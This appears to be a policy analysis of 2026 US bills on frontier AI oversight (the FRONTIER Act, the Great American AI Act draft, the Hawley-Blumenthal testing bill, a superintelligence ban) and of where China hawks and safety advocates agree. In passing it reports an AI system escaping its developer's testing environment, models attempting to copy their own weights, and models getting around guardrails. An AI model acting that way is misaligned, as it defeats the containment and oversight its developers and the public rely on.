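
| Proposal | Sponsors | Models covered | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and pass it to licensed auditors | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
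| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Above 10^26 operations | Publish reports, register and undergo outside audits | Introduced July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Above 10^26 operations | Take part in Energy Department tests | Introduced September 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Superintelligent systems and those with "precursor" traits | Don't build them | Introduced September 2026 |

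Biden's computing threshold appears in three of the four measures. Unlike the hacking benchmark in Executive Order 14409, it does not cover dangerous models trained with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act would make this problem harder to fix, because officials could raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

### A CAISI with a legal foundation

The Great American draft would do the most for CAISI, by establishing the centre in law for the first time. The text for this comes from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act.

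It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's present budget. CAISI could charge large developers and auditors fees to cover its costs. The Commerce Secretary could hire technical staff outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. This would narrow the pay gap with frontier companies, though they would still pay much more.

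Two further provisions respond to problems CAISI has had under Trump. One would give its director a seat in any White House process on AI policy, and the other would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. If these provisions had been law in June 2026, it would have been harder for officials to leave CAISI out of decisions about Anthropic's models.

The draft would require CAISI to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, but developers could still choose whether to hand over their models. Any information a company shared would be exempt from public records requests, and CAISI could publish it only with the company's consent. No government could use the information to regulate the activity it described. Companies would probably share more on these terms, but the draft would also write into law the present arrangement, in which developers largely decide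 what the public learns about their models.

Auditing is the compulsory part of the draft. Each large developer would have to undergo an audit twice a year by an "independent verification organisation", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to both CAISI and the company. CAISI could order extra audits after an incident and revoke the licence of an auditor that did poor work. A developer that refused to be audited would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day.

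Unlike September's accord, the draft gives auditors an outside standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company meets it if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each.

That standard may be hard to apply. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model will help cause a disaster, and a company could justify almost any risk by claiming large enough benefits, such as cures for diseases. The draft also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless they committed wilful misconduct. More firms might become auditors as a result, but the threat of losing their licence would have to be their main reason to be careful.

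The audits would start up to a year after the law passed, and the scheme would expire two years after that unless Congress renewed it. Preemption would expire on the same day, so states could enforce their own laws again.

Some in the industry thought the draft went too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

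### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act keeps the reporting and auditing from the draft but drops the broader plan for CAISI. The bill's powers would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), with three sponsors from each party. One sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited a case, made public that week, of an AI system breaking out of its developer's testing environment.

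The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's full text, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the one below it:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, register, and report on risks from internal use |
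| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act improves on California's SB 53 by counting a company's spending as well as its revenue. A company that has raised billions and trained a powerful model but sold little would escape SB 53's stricter duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could count as large with revenue of just over $50 million in three years.

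The bill is also stricter about incidents. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts, whether or not it injures someone, so a company in OpenAI's position in July would have had to report it within three days. The company would also have had to send the government a summary of the risks from its internal models, normally every three months. But the bill doesn't specify how a company must isolate its test agents. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted to add language on containment.

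Under the bill, a large developer would have to register to develop or operate a frontier model. The company would only have to pay a fee and file details such as its address, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles licensing, but the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete filing.

The emergency power is much stronger. If the Commerce Secretary found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. The Secretary would have to state in every order what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10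 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

In June, the Commerce Department kept two Anthropic models under export controls for 18 days. A provisional order could have lasted just as long, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to explain the danger, tell Anthropic how to fix it, and show an imminent risk of something like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On the public evidence, the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found would have fallen far short of that threshold.

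According to Trahan's summary, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not stop another directive like June's, because Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models. A future Secretary could cite the same concern to use export controls again. To prevent that, the bill would have to directly limit the use of export controls against models.

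LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action on the bill after the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI-related measures cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

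### Compulsory tests and a ban

Only the bill from Hawley (R-Missouri) and Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) would require developers to submit their models for government testing. It would create an evaluation programme at the Energy Department, whose laboratories already have very large computers and staff with nuclear clearances. The department would run classified tests and red-teaming, and check for signs that a model could escape human control, a risk that is not on CAISI's task list.

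The bill would require a developer to take part and give the department what it asked for, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. The developer could not release the model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Publishing a model's weights counts as a release, so the bill would also cover the open-weight models that the framework under Trump's June order leaves out.

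The bill does not require models to pass the tests, though, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly. The Energy Department would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and it would have to consider drastic options, including nationalisation, if superintelligence seemed likely. It is reasonable for officials to see test results before deciding what to forbid, but a company could release a dangerous model while Congress was still considering the recommendations.

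A bill from Sanders and Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November 2026 report in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. The magazine argued that the bill's list of precursor traits was broad enough to criminalise systems people already use. Enforcing such a ban would require a great deal of testing to determine whether each new model had any of the listed traits. Because the results would determine whether a model was legal, developers would have far more reason to dispute them or to hide what their models could do.

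The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 among proposals that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The bill addresses discrimination, which CAISI, the June order and the accord do not cover. It is aimed at systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, so it would apply to many models far less capable than those at the frontier.

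Supporters of any of these ideas could also try to add them to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. The fiscal 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses, but this doesn't affect what companies may sell to anyone else. It is unclear whether the fiscal 2027 bill will go further.

The next Congress may be more willing to act. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that its members have shown interest in heavier regulation but would have to get a bill past a president who prefers lighter regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A bill with sponsors from both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act, is more likely than a ban both to avoid a veto and to win enough votes to override one.

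### What a statute can do that an order can't

A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but needs a statute to compel a private company. Biden's reporting duty and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic both relied on broad readings of laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A statute on frontier models could state what companies must do and set fines for violations, and companies would have much less room to argue that it didn't apply to them.

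A statute also lasts longer, because repealing it takes a vote of both chambers, not just a new president's signature. But Congress can write in an end date, as in the Great American draft, which would expire after three years.

Funding is another difference. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury did not specifically request fiscal 2027 money for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it must set up under the order. The draft would authorise $100 million a year, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The fees would be more dependable because CAISI could spend them without waiting for Congress.

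A law can also protect companies' information more firmly. Federal records law lets agencies withhold material that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure, and an executive order can't create that exemption. Agencies can already withhold classified material and many trade secrets, but a specific exemption from Congress would make developers more comfortable sharing embarrassing test results.

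Neither House text protects the person in charge from political pressure. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director under the draft, and would appoint the new under secretary under the FRONTIER Act. The draft gives the director no fixed term and sets no conditions for removal, so a future Secretary could dismiss a director within days, as the administration did with Collin Burns in April.

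## What domestic oversight do China hawks and AI safety advocates agree on?

China hawks and AI safety advocates both support government testing of frontier models for security threats, though they agree most firmly on keeping advanced chips out of China. Hawks disagree among themselves about making testing compulsory. Senator Josh Hawley has sponsored a bill to require it, and Senator Jim Banks has asked the administration when companies should have to hand over their models. Hawks have had less influence than one might expect on the Trump administration, which has allowed chip sales they opposed. The companies' objections and Trump's preferences probably did more than the hawks to keep testing voluntary.

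### Why voluntary testing looks like the common ground

Testing may have stayed voluntary because hawks want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Testing models for hacking or weapons skills serves that aim, as the Action Plan argued, and a test lasting a few weeks is a small burden on a developer. Reporting duties and licences appeal less to hawks, because filings take up a company's time and a regulator who can refuse a licence can hold a model back while Chinese developers catch up. Advocates would like stronger rules, but they have needed Republican votes to pass anything, and hawks are among the Republicans most willing to treat AI as dangerous. If this explanation is right, voluntary testing is the most that the two groups can achieve together.

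Many Republicans do reason this way about domestic rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies "can self-police" and that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, at a Senate hearing on AI agents that hack other systems, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa also stressed competition with China. Ernst acknowledged people's fears about AI but said "we must continue to innovate", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

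If the explanation is right, people who want strict chip controls should also welcome voluntary tests and oppose compulsory ones. Some hold both positions, but two of the best-known China hawks in the Senate don't.

### The alliance on chips

In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. It would ban exports of the most capable AI chips to adversaries and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before licensing other advanced chips for countries of concern. Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto joined them. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank, endorsed the bill.

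AI safety groups have supported similar measures. Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, campaigned for the bill on hawkish grounds, arguing that America leads the AI race because it has more and better chips, and that China can't compete without them.

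The main opposition came from chipmakers. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied hard against an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had complained that delays in export licensing were "a gift for Huawei", as quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips. Supporters failed to attach the GAIN AI Act to the 2025 defence bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

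Export-control bills made more progress in 2026. By July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of the Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, the last of which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Senators planned to put all three into that year's defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office.

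China hawks' and AI safety advocates' agreement on chip export controls is weak evidence of what both groups would support at home. The controls mostly cost chipmakers money. They impose almost no requirements on the companies that build frontier models, and they weaken those companies' Chinese rivals. A hawk can therefore support the controls without deciding what American model developers should be required to do.

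### Banks and Hawley

Senator Jim Banks is the better test of the explanation because he argues almost entirely from competition with China. *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces a letter he sent on 13 May to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and three other officials, three weeks before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In it, he praised their response to Mythos and criticised "extremely heavy-handed approaches" that he said would give up America's lead.

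But he also asked when companies should be "expected or mandated" to report security information or hand over their models, and which incidents they should have to disclose immediately, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's attempt to copy its own weights elsewhere. He then asked what policies the government would need if a company refused access "for financial or political reasons". The senator probably would not have asked these questions if he were content with voluntary agreements.

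These questions don't commit Banks to supporting a mandate. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026), he broadly supported Trump's order in June and called it a blueprint for dealing with risks beyond hacking. He wanted any voluntary testing to consider whether AI could improve itself without human help.

The July break-in at Hugging Face led Banks to seek broader oversight. In the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he told Bessent that effective oversight had to cover models used only inside companies. He took the idea from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, which had called the lack of any policy on such models a loophole. Banks asked whether a "FINRA for AI" could close it. FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers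 under federal supervision, and brokers who deal with the public must join. An AI regulator with compulsory membership would go well beyond voluntary testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three policy experts, had suggested in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body.

Banks reached this position out of concern about China. Chinese spies may steal a company's best model even if nobody outside the company knows about it, and officials would then not know what America had lost. China hawks can therefore support more oversight of American developers, as long as it doesn't slow them much.

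Hawley, a Missouri Republican, goes further than Banks and for different reasons. He is tough on China, and his 2025 bill would cut American AI development off from it. He told Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum* (2025) that he hoped revelations about Facebook's dealings there would make the bill urgent. But when he and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill for compulsory tests that September, he justified it by the unchecked risks of "Big Tech" to security, civil liberties and workers, and didn't mention China (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

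A year later, Hawley said he was glad the administration was doing some informal testing but wanted to "firm it up". Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that he and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. Their bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, was working on a different bill.

Hawley also chaired the September hearing on AI agents, where he promoted a new bill to make companies liable for reckless design. Three of his five witnesses led AI safety organisations: METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo recommended requiring evaluations during development and internal use, where the government's present testing is weakest. This is the closest cooperation between a hawk and safety advocates on domestic rules, and the rules would be binding. But Roll Call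 says Hawley is at odds with much of his party. Since his case rests on distrust of large technology companies, other hawks have no particular reason to follow him.

### Other Republicans

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina fits the explanation better than either. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised CAISI's partnerships with developers but proposed no new duty for companies.

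Neither chamber has voted on any of the main testing bills, so statements are better evidence of lawmakers' views than votes are. The most relevant vote is the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Banks, Budd, Cotton, Ernst, Hawley and Scott all voted to remove it. Hawks who wanted to protect developers from every duty would be expected to vote to keep the ban, although it had clearly lost by then and some senators probably just joined the winning side. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. He now wants the industry to work out its own rules, some of which Congress could later make law.

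The sponsors of recent bills are more informative. Hawley's is no longer the only proposal for compulsory government tests. In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three serious bills on frontier models, all of which would let the government block a dangerous one:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. It has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.
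- Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. It has no Republican sponsor.
- A revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has no Republican sponsor so far. The July version had three, including Jay Obernolte of California, who is still in talks with her.

Republican support has shrunk as the duties have grown, which fits the explanation. However, the new bills leave stronger state laws in place, while the July bill would have overridden some of them. Many Republicans wanted state laws overridden in exchange for federal rules, so it is hard to tell whether the new duties or the loss of preemption reduced their support. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that combined preemption with a power to block unsafe models. That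 suggests at least some Republicans would accept a strong federal power in exchange for preemption.

### Two former officials

David Feith, who handled technology and national security on Trump's National Security Council, comes closest to the hawk that the explanation describes. On 11 June, he argued to the Senate Banking Committee that strict export controls were consistent with light-touch regulation at home (Feith, 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). He said the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. Feith backed six bills on chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud access and the copying of American models. He warned that biology would probably have its own version of the Mythos shock, but his recommendations did not include testing models.

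A day later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The controls turned out to be the quickest way to burden an American developer, although hawks had argued for years that they would hold back China without doing so.

Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, is harder to classify. In November 2025 he told a House subcommittee that America had denied China the best chips but not the machines that make them. His testimony, *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball, 2025), recommended diplomacy with the allies that sell these machines and, if that failed, American controls on foreign equipment that uses American technology. He was less sure about controlling the chips themselves, warning that Nvidia and AMD could lose the software developers who have made their products the standard.

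Ball thinks the voluntary review in Trump's June order quickly became a licensing system in practice, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, which summarises the essay he wrote after the Anthropic shutdown. He agrees that catastrophic risks are real, but says nobody knows what a company must do to get a model cleared. A developer earns back its training costs in the first few months of broad sales, so each week of delay is expensive. Ball wants Congress to require developers to publish safety plans and have private auditors check whether they follow them. Officials would license the auditors but not review models themselves.

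In his essay, Dean Ball, a former Trump official, prefers a legal duty with known terms to a voluntary test with unknown ones. Ball was about to join OpenAI to lead a new team on frontier policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, but he said the essay gave his own views. OpenAI had asked for something similar in early June, and was seeking more federal law than some China hawks were. It wanted Congress to adopt the main requirements of recent state laws, preempt the states, and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

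### The positions compared

A dash in the table means that the person or group didn't address the question in the statements discussed here.

| | Chip export controls | Voluntary testing | Compulsory testing | Compute reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Banks | Stricter | Supports it and wants it to cover more risks | Asked when it should apply | Asked when companies should have to report threats and incidents |
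| Josh Hawley | Would cut AI ties with China | Glad of it but wants firmer rules | Sponsors a bill to require it | His bill covers developers above Biden's computing threshold |
| Ted Budd | – | Supports it | – | – |
| David Feith | Stricter | – | Defends a light touch at home | – |
| Dean Ball | Stricter on chipmaking machines, cautious on chips | Says it has become compulsory in practice | Prefers private audits | Would regulate companies, not individual models |
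| Americans for Responsible Innovation | – | Wants the rules published | Welcomed Hawley's bill | – |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Stricter, with ways to check where chips are | Welcomed CAISI's role | – | – |

Nobody in the table called for a return of the quarterly reports on large training runs that Biden's officials proposed. Hawley's bill uses Biden's threshold only to decide which developers must take part in testing. Still, Banks's questions partly overlap with Biden's survey, which asked companies how they protected their models' weights. Hawks could probably accept a duty to report stolen weights and models that escape control.

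The two groups therefore agree on more than voluntary testing. Banks, Hawley and the advocates all want officials to find out quickly when a model breaks into someone else's systems, and all of them worry about models that the public can't see. They disagree about rules that might slow American developers, most clearly over automated AI research. Banks told officials in May that systems able to build better AI systems might be the most important threshold of all, and that America had to reach it before China. Many safety advocates consider building such systems the most dangerous step a company could take. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast companies' models improve, which Hashim and colleagues count among its greatest strengths.

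### How much influence do hawks have?

Hawks have had less influence over chip exports, their main concern, than one would expect from their numbers in Congress. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Saleem reported that the Republican chair of the House committee on China demanded an explanation, while Sacks defended the reversal. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the administration also approved sales of the much more capable H200 in December, after a campaign by Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

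Feith lists other disappointments. After Beijing threatened to retaliate, the Commerce Department shelved a rule against restricted Chinese companies buying through their subsidiaries. In June 2026 it was also on course to add fewer foreign companies to its main blacklist than in any year for a decade. A plausible reason, given by a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, is that the administration tends to assume that whatever is good for American companies is good for national security.

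Hawks have won some of these fights. Nvidia still can't sell its best chips, the Blackwell line, to Chinese buyers. China had also received no H200s by April 2026, though Feith thinks Beijing's reluctance may be the reason. Congress has also become more hostile to Nvidia. At hearings in early December, members of both parties attacked Huang over the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he hadn't known about it.

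Domestic oversight doesn't divide the administration into China hawks and doves either. Bessent and Susie Wiles favour some review, while Sacks and Emil Michael are wary of it. Sacks, the best-known opponent of domestic review, also argued for selling chips to China. Bessent hoped to discuss a similar framework with the Chinese government, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Banks would accept such talks only on policies that America would adopt even if China cheated.

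The two camps differ mainly over how far the government should interfere with a booming industry. Kupor, who helps run the task force that has to reconcile them, warned Curi against writing rigid rules based on "a static set of knowledge". That argument concerns regulation in general and doesn't depend on a view about China.

### Four other explanations for voluntary testing

If hawks don't run the administration's AI policy, something else must have kept testing voluntary, and the most direct evidence is for industry lobbying. WIRED's sources said that Trump dropped the order on 21 May after AI companies and Sacks warned that a 90-day review would be too burdensome. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived it, and Trump approved it on 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry supported a 30-day review. This account suggests that the review period was shortened after the signing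 was postponed.

However, lobbying explains the order's terms better than it explains why the order was issued. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the White House that their models were growing more powerful and that it couldn't put off an order forever. They wanted a review, provided its terms were acceptable to them.

Trump's own preference mattered too. In September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that "we already have tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call. He seems to dislike binding rules but not government power. Voluntary review suits him because it commits him to nothing and leaves him free to act against a company when he chooses. His preference for discretion explains the June shutdown of Anthropic's models better than the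 hawks' supposed bargain does. People who supported voluntary testing because it didn't slow American companies are unlikely to have chosen a measure that took an American model off the market.

The shock of Mythos explains the timing of CAISI's new agreements and Trump's order, which both came within about two months of the model's announcement. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, also credits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and evidence of models getting around their guardrails. But OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to voluntary tests in August 2024, long before Mythos. If anything, the shock made some officials want more than voluntary tests. Some had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI" before the May draft, according to Lennett, but the order expressly ruled out licensing.

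The oldest cause is weak legal authority. Biden wanted binding rules, but his AI Safety Institute still had to ask companies for access, so testing was voluntary before hawks had any influence in the Trump White House. A president who is willing to stretch other laws has less need for a statute, though, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed. Trump's officials could at least have tried to revive Biden's reporting requirement, but they chose not to.

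The law made voluntary testing the starting point, and Mythos gave officials a reason to expand it. The companies' objections and Trump's dislike of binding rules then kept it from becoming compulsory. China hawks played a smaller part, mostly by giving Republicans a reason to support an office Biden had founded. Their opposition to stronger rules might matter more if Congress came close to passing a compulsory testing bill.

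### Should advocates accept the security argument?

AI safety advocates have good reasons to work within a policy that justifies testing on national security grounds. The policy has kept government testers in contact with developers under an administration that removed "safety" from the testing office's name. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* welcomed CAISI's evaluations alongside stricter chip controls, and noted that the White House had adopted several of the institute's recommended priorities. Peter Wildeford, the institute's chief advisory executive, called the plan "just the beginning".

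The definition of a security threat can also broaden. Lutnick's June 2025 list of threats for CAISI left out models that act on their own. Less than a year later, Banks asked how the government could assess "loss of control to AI systems themselves", and by August he wanted oversight of internal models. He could raise both concerns and still talk about China. In February, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told the New York Times that the political winds "have shifted in our direction". The letters from Banks suggest that Steinhauser was right about at least one important Republican.

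The strongest argument against framing oversight as a security issue is that it makes secrecy easy to defend. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models. The signers ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation. They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that sharing it with only the largest companies could disadvantage smaller developers and encourage regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it oversees. They also said Congress needed to see the framework to write good law. The letter still endorsed the goal of keeping America's lead over China.

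Trahan has drawn a similar conclusion about where oversight belongs. At a Washington event that also featured Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, she said her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". That would not guarantee independence. PBS News has reported that the White House asked staff at Commerce's testing centre to report to it informally. But a civilian department would still have less reason to classify its work.

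Hawley's bill would have the Energy Department look for threats to civil liberties, competition and jobs, none of which CAISI has to consider in American models. If advocates cite only cyberattacks and weapons when arguing for oversight, they make it harder to bring those subjects back. Protecting the public by restricting who can use the best models carries another risk because, as Ball argues, the people with access would mostly be those who already have the most economic and political power.

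Advocates can accept government tests without accepting every policy around them. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed CAISI's creation, then backed compulsory testing when Hawley proposed it. Its president, Brad Carson, called Hawley's bill "a serious attempt" at accountability for developers at the highest level (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). The group later campaigned against the secrecy of the June framework.

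Preemption is a harder problem because it would require advocates to give up state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included audits and an emergency power to suspend models, but it still lost some advocates' support because it would have overridden those laws. A weaker federal law, limited to voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical threats, would be a poor replacement for the enforceable duties that California already imposes.
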